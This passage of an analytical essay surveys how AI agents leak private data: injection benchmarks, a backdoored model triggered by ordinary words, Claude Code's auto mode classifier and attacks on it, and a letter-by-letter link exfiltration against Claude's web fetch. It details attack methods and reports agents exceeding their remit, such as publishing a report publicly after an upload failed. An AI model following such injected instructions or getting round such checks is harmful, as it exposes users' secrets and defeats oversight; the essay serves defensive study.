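Most models leaked some data in around 20% of scenarios, while Llama 4 did so in 40% and GPT-4o in 7.8%. The attacks also disrupted the customers' own tasks, and most models lost between 15 and 50 percentage points of utility. GPT-3.5 Turbo unexpectedly did slightly better under attack.

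The models leaked passwords less readily than other data. The request for the password alone failed against every model except Llama 4. The request that left the password out was the most effective, and it worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 93% of scenarios. When an injection asked for a password along with other details, models often withheld the password and sent the rest, but asking for more details made them more likely to leak the password too. With one other detail in the request, only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 4 ever leaked the password, in three and two scenarios out of 16. With two other details, four of the six models did. Alizadeh and colleagues think the models probably withheld passwords because of safety training. If so, that training offers little protection for most of what an office assistant reads, because a contract or a home address isn't obviously secret.

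The researchers then wrote 32 more tasks, bringing the total to 48, and tested four of AgentDojo's defences on GPT-4o with both sets. The first defence puts markers around everything the tools return and tells the model to ignore instructions between the markers. The second repeats the customer's request after each tool call. The third is a classifier that stops the agent if it detects an injection, and the fourth is the tool filter.

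| Defence | Benign utility, 16 tasks | Attack success, 16 tasks | Benign utility, 48 tasks | Attack success, 48 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 7.8% | 81.2% | 11.4% |
| Markers | 78.8% | 7.0% | 73.1% | 10.3% |
| Repeated request | 25.0% | 0% | 79.1% | 7.3% |
| Injection detector | 43.8% | 0% | 47.9% | 1.5% |
| Tool filter | 50.0% | 3.1% | 83.3% | 1.0% |

The tool filter reduced GPT-4o's usefulness by more than a third on the original 16 tasks, but did not reduce it on the full set of 48. With the filter, GPT-4o completed 8 of the 16 tasks (50.0%) and 40 of the 48 (83.3%). If it again completed 8 of the original tasks in the second test, it must have completed all 32 new ones. Many of the new tasks are simple requests, such as asking for the current balance, so the model can easily choose the tools in advance. Several of the original tasks tell the agent to read a file and act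 on what it finds there, and Debenedetti and colleagues expected the filter to fail in that situation.

Alizadeh and colleagues give margins of error of well under one percentage point for GPT-4o's leak rates on the 16 tasks, which seems far too narrow. A rate of 7.8% is 5 scenarios out of 64, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 17%. The zeros in the table are uncertain too, since two defences that stopped every attack on the smaller set let some through on the larger one.

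Leaks were most common when the customer's task resembled the attack. Across the 48 tasks, attacks succeeded more often when the customer was asking for account information or changing a profile or security setting than when the customer was sending money or reviewing spending. One explanation is that a request to look up the balance and email it somewhere seems like part of a customer's request to look up the balance. But a task that retrieves account details also brings more private data into the context, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

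### Present models

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly, and on much newer models, how an attack's resemblance to the user's task affects its success. The researchers kept AgentDojo's user tasks and changed the attackers' goals. If a user asks for a recurring payment of 50.00, a standard attack tries to get the agent to do something unrelated, such as change the account password. The new attacks ask for a payment on the wrong date, or for 51.00. The researchers classed the new goals as incorrect, harmful or both, and allowed three attempts at each point where an injection could enter. The table gives the share of those points at which at least one attempt succeeded. The models had no added defences, and the tests ended in September 2026.

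| Model | Standard attack | Incorrect variant of the task | Harmful variant of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |

The first column includes attacks much like the standard ones that succeeded against GPT-4o almost half the time in 2024, and current models resist nearly all of them. Part of the gap between the columns comes from the scoring. A standard attack counted as a success only if it changed the simulated record, whereas a variant counted as soon as the agent called the right tool with the right details. Gong and colleagues therefore don't claim that an attacker with a fixed goal would do better by disguising it as part of the task.

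Most of these wrong actions are not leaks either, but some leaks would look very similar. If Anna asks her assistant to email a salary report to a colleague, changing the recipient alters the task only slightly but sends the attacker the whole report. The tool filter would not prevent this, because Anna's task needs the email-sending tool.

Attackers who adjust their wording also succeed more often than the standard figures suggest. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a program that generates and refines injections. Standard attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro less than 10% of the time, and an injection filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero but also lowered benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. The refined attacks got past the filter 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% of the time in banking. Attacks were more successful when the user's request was vague. On an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash,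 the refined attacks succeeded in 13.9% of banking cases where the user fully specified the task and 66.7% of those where the user left the agent to decide what to do.

*IterInject* (2026) also refined its attacks over several rounds, but it is more informative about leaks because it measured how often models obtained the data separately from how often they sent it out. The DeepSeek model obtained the data every time and sent it 89.8% of the time. The Qwen model obtained it 62.5% of the time and sent it 60.2% of the time. Only the MiniMax model often obtained the data without sending it: it obtained the data 75.0% of the time and sent it 44.5% of the time.

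A low average success rate for attacks can also hide specific weaknesses. In the public competition described earlier, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but Dziemian and colleagues report that contestants got it to carry out 13 of 37 harmful behaviours at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out all 37 at least once.

### Silent Egress: watching the network

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent by recording its network traffic, whereas users normally judge an assistant by its answers, as do many safety tests. The researchers, who work at eBay, ran everything on their own computers with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. They first placed a secret in the model's context, such as an API key (a password that programs use to identify themselves). The user's message always asked for a summary of a web page, and the software automatically fetched the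 page and added its title, description and text to the context, as many chat programs do. The page contained instructions to send the secret to a server that the researchers controlled.

The researchers hid the instructions in one of four parts of the page: the title, the description, the body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through a chain of redirects, and the instructions were to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of them (88.1%). In 95% of those cases, the summary shown to the user gave no sign of this. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

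Splitting the secret helps an attacker because a filter that looks for complete passwords may miss a request with only four characters in it, but it also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. On average across the published results, the agent contacted the server in about 99% of runs when it had to send the secret whole and about 77% when it had to split it, though a contact doesn't mean that all four pieces arrived. Lan and colleagues report that the first request contained recognisable secret data in 96.7% of runs with a whole secret and 26.3% with a split one. For split secrets, they report a lower figure, 15.8%, for the first three requests together. This is impossible under their own definition, since anything in the first request is also in the first three. It is plausible that splitting the secret lowers the leak rate, but the exact rates for split secrets aren't reliable.

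The team tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs each. Without any defence, every run leaked data. Telling the model to treat web content as data and never as commands reduced the leak rate to 66.7%. Putting markers around the page's text made no difference on its own, but combining it with the instruction reduced the rate to 56.7%. An allowlist of permitted domains stopped every leak. The agent still followed the injected instructions and tried to contact the attacker's server in all 30 runs, but the software blocked each request.

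The agent also leaked nothing under either of two filters that checked outgoing web addresses, one for words such as "password" and one for random-looking strings, but those results are harder to interpret. With the second filter running, the agent never tried to contact the attacker's server. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when a monitor is active, but a filter that acts only after the model has written its request shouldn't change what the model writes. The allowlist result is more convincing, but the attacker's server in that test was not on the list, and the attacks on Copilot got past similar lists by finding a permitted server that would pass the data on.

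Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the 88.1% comes from a small model under conditions that favoured the attacker. They also argue that more capable models could do worse, because they follow instructions more reliably. In another test with a secret in the context, *The Framing Gap* (2026) found that more capable models resisted ordinary injections better, with success falling from 19.5% for Llama 3.1 8B to 10.0% for GPT-4o mini and zero for GPT-4o. Rewording the attacks brought leaks back. A standing instruction not to disclose the secret "in any form" then reduced success from 31.9% to zero, but success was 48.8% with an instruction that listed particular forbidden behaviours without that phrase. Because the results depend so much on the instruction's wording, this defence is hard to trust against an attacker who can reword the attack.

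### A tampered model that needs no injection

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker wrote something that the model read. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) tampered with the model instead. Anyone can take an open model, train it further and put it online as, say, an assistant for people who care for relatives with dementia. The researchers trained three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters this way to respond to certain combinations of ordinary words. One combination for carers was "memory" and "care".

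Certain words in a user's question trigger a hidden behaviour in the model, called a backdoor. The model first calls the tool that reads its stored notes about the user. It then encodes what it finds and puts it in the address of a request that looks like a web search but goes to the attacker's server. The user still gets a helpful answer.

The backdoor worked on more than 94% of questions containing its trigger words, for all three models and in all three subject areas. When the trigger had two or more words, fewer than 0.3% of ordinary questions set it off. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested the model's ability would be unlikely to notice the backdoor. The user data was invented and the tools ran in a sandbox.

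Zhang and Pei also had the attacker's server return relevant text that nudged the model to ask for details it hadn't yet collected. Between 81% and 87% of these replies got past the filters the researchers tested. They calculated rather than measured how much a longer conversation would reveal, and call the result an upper bound because it assumes the user keeps answering.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment strong evidence that the attack is feasible, but not that it is common. The attack requires the victim to install the model and connect it to stored personal data and to a tool that can contact any server. The paper describes these choices as realistic but avoidable.

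The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that a theft needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The model had private data and an outbound channel, but the first leak required no untrusted content. An innocent question from the user triggered it, because the attacker's instructions were already in the model's parameters. Willison's checklist is based on the assumption that the model has not been tampered with and that attacks come from what it reads. If a model comes from an unknown source, keeping untrusted content out of its context is not enough to prevent leaks. Blocking access to the private data or the outbound channel would still work, provided that ordinary software enforces the block, since a tampered model can't be relied on to follow instructions or refuse bad requests. Zhang and Pei recommend limiting which servers the tools may contact and preventing any one task from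 both reading stored data and sending requests, but they did not test either measure.

### Whether any experiment varied the distance

None of these experiments varied how directly the model could access the data while keeping everything else the same. Silent Egress always put the secret in the context, and the tampered models always had to fetch the data with one tool call. The banking study varied the tasks, injections and defences, but none of the defences restricted the model's access to the customer's details.

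*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that filled in web forms, such as a request to return a purchase, for a user who had supplied a summary of the relevant facts. The forms contained no prompt injection, but they asked for one item that was missing from the summary, and their help text suggested that further details would be useful. The missing item was in files or account pages that the agent could open but the user hadn't offered. Many agents looked there. Completed forms averaged about 37% on two scales where 100% would mean submitting every kind of sensitive information in the test.

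The researchers compared five conditions, in which the agent had a complete summary, an incomplete one or none, with or without instructions about which sources to use. The agent could open the sensitive files in every condition, and only the instructions discouraged it from doing so. The strictest instructions raised the share of forms completed without improper disclosure from 10.3% to 23.3%, but agents given them completed only 29.8% of the forms in total. In the medical test, these agents still opened sensitive files but stopped submitting what they found.

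A check just before submission did much better. A second model deleted any optional entry that the user's summary didn't support, which removed over 96% of the improper disclosures without reducing the number of completed forms. The check had to leave required entries alone, and GPT-5.4 sometimes put private details in those. The check also depends on a model's judgement, so it isn't an enforced barrier, and it filters what the agent submits without restricting what data the agent can read.

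*Minim* (2026) varies what the agent sees by comparing full web pages with versions that leave out private details the task doesn't need. It measures how much unnecessary information reaches the agent, but not how much an attacker can extract. Researchers have also run CaMeL on AgentDojo, but CaMeL both separates planning from untrusted data and restricts where data may go, so we can't tell from its score how much of the benefit comes from the separation.

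The results do support two points made earlier. The allowlist in *Silent Egress* stopped every leak even though the secret was in the context. The agents in *IterInject* often fetched the data and then sent it, so putting data behind a tool call protects it only weakly if the software always performs the call.

No one yet knows how much keeping a model away from private data reduces leaks by itself. Silent Egress found leaks in 88.1% of runs and the banking study found them in 11.4% of GPT-4o's scenarios, but comparing these results can't isolate the effect of distance, because the models, attacks and tasks were all different. A proper test would keep the model, injections and outbound tools the same and change only which of the four arrangements described earlier the software uses. The 48 banking tasks would suit this test well. They range from summarising a hundred transactions by category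 to refunding a single payment, so the test could also measure which kinds of work each arrangement prevents.

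## Claude Code's auto mode: leaving the model near the data and blocking harmful actions

A programming agent is hard to keep away from private data because it can't repair code it can't read. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, usually runs on a developer's own computer, which may hold unpublished source code, API keys and customers' records. It reads and edits files, looks things up on the web and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything the developer could, including uploading files. Web pages and other people's software bring in untrusted content, so Claude Code normally has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

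Anthropic lets Claude Code keep its access to private data and relies on the model to resist injected instructions and on a check of the actions it attempts. Developers used to approve these actions themselves, one at a time. Since August 2026, a second model has done the checking by default on most of Anthropic's plans, in a setting called auto mode.

### Approval fatigue

In the older setting, now called Manual, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. A developer may get dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day, and many people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

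Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work and only 3% of the requests to carry out a single action, which Anthropic takes as evidence that people examine plans more closely. The gap may exaggerate their inattention to single actions, because a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

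Many users had switched permission requests off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all checks, and 43% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let Claude run any program in a language such as Python. Such a rule permits almost everything, because a Python program can delete or upload files itself. For these users, auto mode checks actions that previously ran with almost no checks.

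Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the fixed order in which the software checks each action. It first applies any rules the user or their company has set to allow a command, forbid it or require a person's approval. With few exceptions, it then allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. Everything else goes to the classifier, a language model that allows or blocks the action. After a block, Claude receives a refusal and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row,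 or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

Auto mode does little to keep Claude away from data. The first time Claude opens a file outside the project folder, the software prompts the user to keep allowing such reads or block them from then on. Claude can read freely inside the folder, so a file of passwords can end up in the same context as a stranger's web page.

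Suppose Ben, a developer at Anna's company, asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. One of the files Claude reads contains an injected instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and Claude tries to follow it. The classifier receives Ben's request, the commands Claude proposes to run and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. It doesn't receive the file with the injection or Claude's explanation of what it is doing. Ben asked only for a working test, and the command would send passwords to an unknown server, so the classifier can block it without seeing the injected instruction.

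Anthropic withholds the contents of files and web pages from the classifier because hostile text arrives through them. It also withholds Claude's explanations because a persuasive one might lead the classifier to a bad decision. Without this material, the classifier compares the command with what Ben authorised, which Hardy's compiler had no way to do.

The separation has a gap because the classifier reads the project's CLAUDE.md, and if Ben downloaded the project from a stranger, the stranger may have written that file. Anthropic already ignores auto mode settings stored in the project folder, because a stranger could otherwise use them to grant the project permissions.

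The classifier's strictest built-in rule forbids sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. Ben can't override it by asking. He has to leave auto mode or run the command himself. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, which auto mode blocked. No attacker was involved, and Claude was trying to finish the job.

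By default, "outside" means everywhere except the project folder and the online copies of the project that were already set up when the session began. A company can add its own servers to the trusted list. The list resembles the allowlist in Copilot's Content Security Policy, but its entries are descriptions in ordinary language and a model decides whether a destination fits them, so auto mode is not an enforced barrier. A rule that forbids a command outright is closer to one, because ordinary software applies it before the classifier runs.

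### A filter that cannot read what the model can

Anthropic also uses a separate program to scan files, web pages and command output for injections. If the program finds one, it adds a warning to the context before Claude reads the text, but it doesn't remove the text.

Filters on incoming text can fail when the model can read something that the filter can't. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack on xAI's chatbot Grok, in which the security company put encrypted instructions on a web page. When a user asked Grok to summarize the page, it ran code to decrypt the instructions, then followed them and sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and messages from the conversation to an outside server. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) explains that guardrails classify a prompt's text without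 executing it, so they couldn't detect the harmful instructions while they were encrypted.

Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June, could still reproduce it on 19 August, and published its account the next day. Adversa AI sells a product that it says stops such attacks.

A check on actions is less exposed to this trick because the agent still has to send private data to a server the user never mentioned, whether or not the instructions were encrypted. By contrast, Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak had only the wording of an email to examine.

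### How often the classifier is wrong

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is biased towards blocking. If that answer is to block, the second stage reasons at length about the same action and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
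| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but roughly triples the share of exfiltration attempts that get through. The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

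Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. It shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. The main change was to give the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The share of all attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

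These rates describe the classifier alone. To steal data through an injection, an attacker must also get the agent to follow it, and Anthropic argues that getting past both is much harder than getting past either one. The chance of a leak would be the product of their failure rates only if the two failed independently, but an attacker will look for an injection that makes the agent write a command the classifier will allow.

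### The comparison with human reviewers

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered Claude's permission requests. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a request. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

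Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so asking them to review everything it allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also became less careful over time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

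Developers at work would probably do better than 13.6%, because the testers had no code or data of their own at risk. Developers would have to do several times better to match the classifier. The study's commands were dangerous in various ways, and Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for those that would have leaked data.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because a model graded the harm and users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

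### What zero successes in 720 attempts supports

Anthropic commissioned a second test, on prompt injection, from a company called Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, and in each one a successful attack would have leaked sensitive data, committed financial fraud or done some other irreversible harm. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which has a comparable automatic check called Auto-review.

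Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. The wording is ambiguous, but the published percentages show that each model faced 720 attempts, rather than the three sharing them. Without auto mode, the models' average success rate was 0.09%, which matches 2 successes in 2,160 attempts but no whole number of successes in 720. The counts below are derived from the percentages in the same way.

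| Agent | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0 of 2,160 | 0% |
| Three Claude models, checks bypassed | 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

Zero successes don't prove that the success rate is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the success rate p at which n independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

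p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 720 attempts on one model, the bound is about 0.4%. At that rate, by the repeated-attempts formula, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success within 167 tries.

But ten runs of the same attack in the same scenario are probably not independent. If an attack that fails once tends to fail every time, the nine repeats add little information, and the test has closer to 72 observations. The bound is then about 4%, so as many as one scenario in 25 could be vulnerable. The right figure probably lies between the two bounds, depending on how much the outcome varies between repeats. Testing three models doesn't help much, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

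The test is also mainly evidence that the Claude models resist this set of injections, and it provides very little evidence about auto mode itself. The models had already resisted all but two of the attacks with their checks bypassed. If auto mode had made no difference, and two successes were the expected number, a second set of 2,160 independent attempts would still have produced no successes about 14% of the time. For Codex, whose model was easier to fool, the automatic check made a clear difference, cutting successful attacks by about 70%.

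Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. Anthropic adds that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review, which might do better.

### Attackers who adapt

Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were new to every model in the published results, so the attackers couldn't reword them after a failure. A real attacker can, because anyone can install Claude Code and try injections on their own computer until one works.

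In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods that learn from each defence's responses. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

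One of their methods is an automated search in which a language model proposes an injection, software tries it on the defended agent, and a second model scores the result. The first model uses the scores to write better injections, for up to 800 attempts. On AgentDojo scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, a standard attack succeeded 28% of the time against a defence that puts markers around untrusted text, and 21% against one that repeats the user's request. The search raised these figures to 99% and 95%. The banking study had tested similar defences only against fixed injections.

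The GPT-5 Mini result is the most relevant to the zero in 720. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the standard attack every time, yet the search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. Half of those successes took 58 attempts or fewer. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together broke every scenario they were given, including those where the search failed.

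These results don't carry over directly to auto mode. Nasr and colleagues report results for Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4 and Command A, but not for any Claude model. The filters they defeated also read the attacker's text, whereas auto mode's classifier normally doesn't, so an attacker can reach it only indirectly, through the commands the agent writes. That should make it harder for attackers to adapt, but only a test in which they can adjust to auto mode would show how much harder. Carlini, who works at Anthropic, also contributed to the company's August article, so Anthropic is presumably familiar with the argument.

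### Malicious software packages

The day after Anthropic published its results, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the human comparison. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result, which a member of the Claude Code team had described on Twitter as "defeating the lethal trifecta".

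Willison's main objection concerns packages, the ready-made software that programmers download and build on. A package's testing instructions might tell the agent to first fetch some files using a malicious helper program, which then sends out all the data it can find. Programmers routinely install and run helpers, so the agent's command looks harmless. Once the helper is running, it can open its own connections without any further action by Claude. Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

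Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to him directly, but its documentation covers part of the problem. By default, the classifier blocks commands that download code and run it. A company can also name an internal package registry, a store of packages for its staff, and the classifier then blocks installations that bypass it. But Anthropic lets Claude install any package that the project's own files list as a requirement, so auto mode will normally allow a malicious package if it is on that list. Manual approval would probably not help much, since few developers inspect every package that a project requires.

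On 26 August Rehberger, who had reported the ChatGPT image flaw in 2023, published an attack that got Claude Code to run malicious code in auto mode with Opus 5. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs. Another version succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in a second. The samples are small, but they rule out a success rate near 0.4% for this attack. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

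In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) later accepted a reader's point that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed instructions from the attacker's website. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, which covered only injections. But malicious code running with the developer's permissions can read their files and send them elsewhere, no matter how it came to run. Willison mentions no fix in the post.

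### What the approach preserves

In auto mode, Claude keeps its access to the project's files, the shell and the web, so it can still do most kinds of work. Auto mode also saves developers time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Users at businesses that adopted auto mode also completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), though early adopters may differ from other teams in ways that affect this figure.

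At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, auto mode would mistakenly block about one action in every 250. Claude can usually find another way, so a mistaken block tends to force a retry rather than end the task. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct. Filters that reject suspicious text are much more disruptive. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's tasks without a filter, but only 39% with either of two such filters. Anthropic hasn't reported an equivalent score for auto mode, so its effect on task completion is unclear.

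Auto mode slows some work. By default, the classifier blocks software releases to customers, changes to shared infrastructure, and transfers to company servers that nobody has listed as trusted. A company has to describe its systems before auto mode stops blocking routine work on them. Each check also adds a short delay, mostly to shell commands and network requests.

Rehberger and Willison recommend running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, and keeping passwords and personal folders out of it. This again keeps the model away from the data, so a malicious package could steal only what was in the sandbox. Anthropic also considers sandboxes safe, but objects that someone must configure each new capability and that any task needing the network weakens the isolation. Developers can use auto mode and a sandbox together. Anthropic recommends auto mode for tasks where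 the user trusts the general direction, but not as a substitute for reviewing sensitive operations.

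## Claude's web access: limiting which addresses the model may open

Auto mode relies on a model's judgement of each command. For web browsing in its chat product, also called Claude, Anthropic uses a fixed rule instead. Ordinary software decides which web addresses the model may open, regardless of what the model has read. The rule restricts what Claude can send out but doesn't reduce its access to the user's private data.

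In *The Memory Heist*, the programmer Ayush Paul (2026) describes two kinds of memory that store this data. Once a day, software condenses the user's recent conversations into a few paragraphs, which it copies into the context of every new conversation. Claude can also search the full history, including older conversations, with a single tool call. People tell assistants about their health, their relationships and confidential work, so these memories can be as sensitive as the contents of a mailbox.

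Claude can also search the web and open pages with a fetch tool. These tools expose it to untrusted content and give it a way to send data out, so the chat product has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

### A rule about where addresses come from

The fetch tool can request a page but can't upload a file or send a message, so an attacker can get data out only by putting it in the address, as in the attack on Anna's mailbox. Anthropic's rule prevents this by letting the tool open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

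According to *Web fetch tool*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude can open an address only if it came from a user's message, a tool the developer runs, or an earlier search or fetch. Claude can't open an address that it composed itself or produced by running code. Paul found much the same rule in the chat product, where Claude could open links on pages it had already fetched.

Suppose a web page tells Claude to add Anna's home town to the end of an address on the attacker's server and then open that address. The attacker doesn't know the town, so the finished address isn't on the page or anywhere else in the conversation, and the software blocks it. This works without detecting the injection or determining whether a home town is private. Paul tested this by asking Claude to open an address on his own server that ended with his name, and the request failed.

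Willison (2025) examined the rule when Anthropic released the tool to developers. He thought the ban on addresses composed by Claude was its most protective part, but he had hoped Anthropic would allow only addresses from the user. He also noted that a "user message" often contains other people's text. If a developer's program pastes an email into the message, the rule allows Claude to open any link in that email.

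Anthropic's documentation warned of "residual risk" and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Anthropic's own chat product combined the tool with stored memories about users and access to the open web.

### One link per letter

A page's owner chooses its links, and Claude was allowed to open any of them. Paul built a site whose home page had a link for each letter of the alphabet, and asked Claude to open the one for the first letter of his name. His server logged a request for the page "a".

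He then extended the site so that every page linked to 27 more, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. The page "a" linked to "aa", "ab" and so on. The server created each page when Claude requested it, so Paul didn't have to prepare trillions of them in advance. When he asked Claude to spell out his name, the log showed ten requests after the home page, each one character longer than the last. The final one contained his first name, a hyphen and his surname.

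Claude took each of these addresses from the page it had just read, so the software correctly allowed every request under its rule. The information was in which links Claude chose, and the rule didn't restrict that choice.

### How much a choice of links can carry

Information theory measures such choices in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a page has N links and Claude opens one of them, the choice carries at most

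log2(N) bits

One choice among 26 links can carry at most log2(26), or about 4.7 bits. If each choice is among N links, k choices allow N^k possible paths through the site, so they can carry at most k × log2(N) bits. Ten choices among 26 links can distinguish all 26^10 strings of ten letters, or about 141 trillion, which is about 47 bits.

An attacker can reduce the number of fetches by putting more links on each page:

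| Links on each page | Most bits per fetch | Fetches for any ten-letter name |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 48 |
| 26, one per letter | 4.7 | 10 |
| 676, one per pair of letters | 9.4 | 5 |

The table leaves out the fetch that opens the home page, since it involves no choice. Its figures are for an attacker who knows nothing about the name. Most strings of ten letters aren't names, so an attacker could often learn the name from a single fetch by using a page with links for a thousand common first names.

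*The Read-Only Lie*, a personal blog post by dyb, estimates that the name, employer and home town Paul extracted came to only about 30 characters in total. At 27 links per page, leaking them takes about 30 fetches and transmits about 143 bits, or roughly 18 bytes.

### Getting Claude to cooperate

In these first tests, Paul himself asked Claude to spell the name. In a real attack, the web page would have to get Claude to do it. Paul found simple injections unreliable, and a story about a loyalty scheme failed because Claude treated it as suspicious.

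The version that worked was a coffee shop's website behind a fake security check. The check was made to look like it came from Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites from automated visitors. According to the check, an AI assistant could enter once it had identified the person it was working for, and it had to do so letter by letter because of Anthropic's limits on Claude's fetch tool.

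Claude leaked Paul's full name, employer and home town, which is a common answer to security questions. The conversation on his screen did not show the leak. According to dyb, Paul had never told Claude his home town, and Claude inferred it from the name of a high school hackathon. Even if a user deletes a fact from Claude's memory, Claude may therefore still be able to infer it from what remains.

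The server showed the fake check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* points out that a person who opened the same link would see a normal website, but asking Claude to summarise it would trigger the attack. Users therefore can't check what Claude read by opening the page themselves.

### Anthropic's response and what browsing lost

According to Willison (2026), Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it did not pay him a bounty. Outsiders can't verify this, but the route wasn't hidden, because the developer documentation had listed earlier fetches as a source of permitted addresses since 2025. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from opening links found in fetched pages. Claude can still read the home page of a site like Paul's, but it can't follow the links to the letters.

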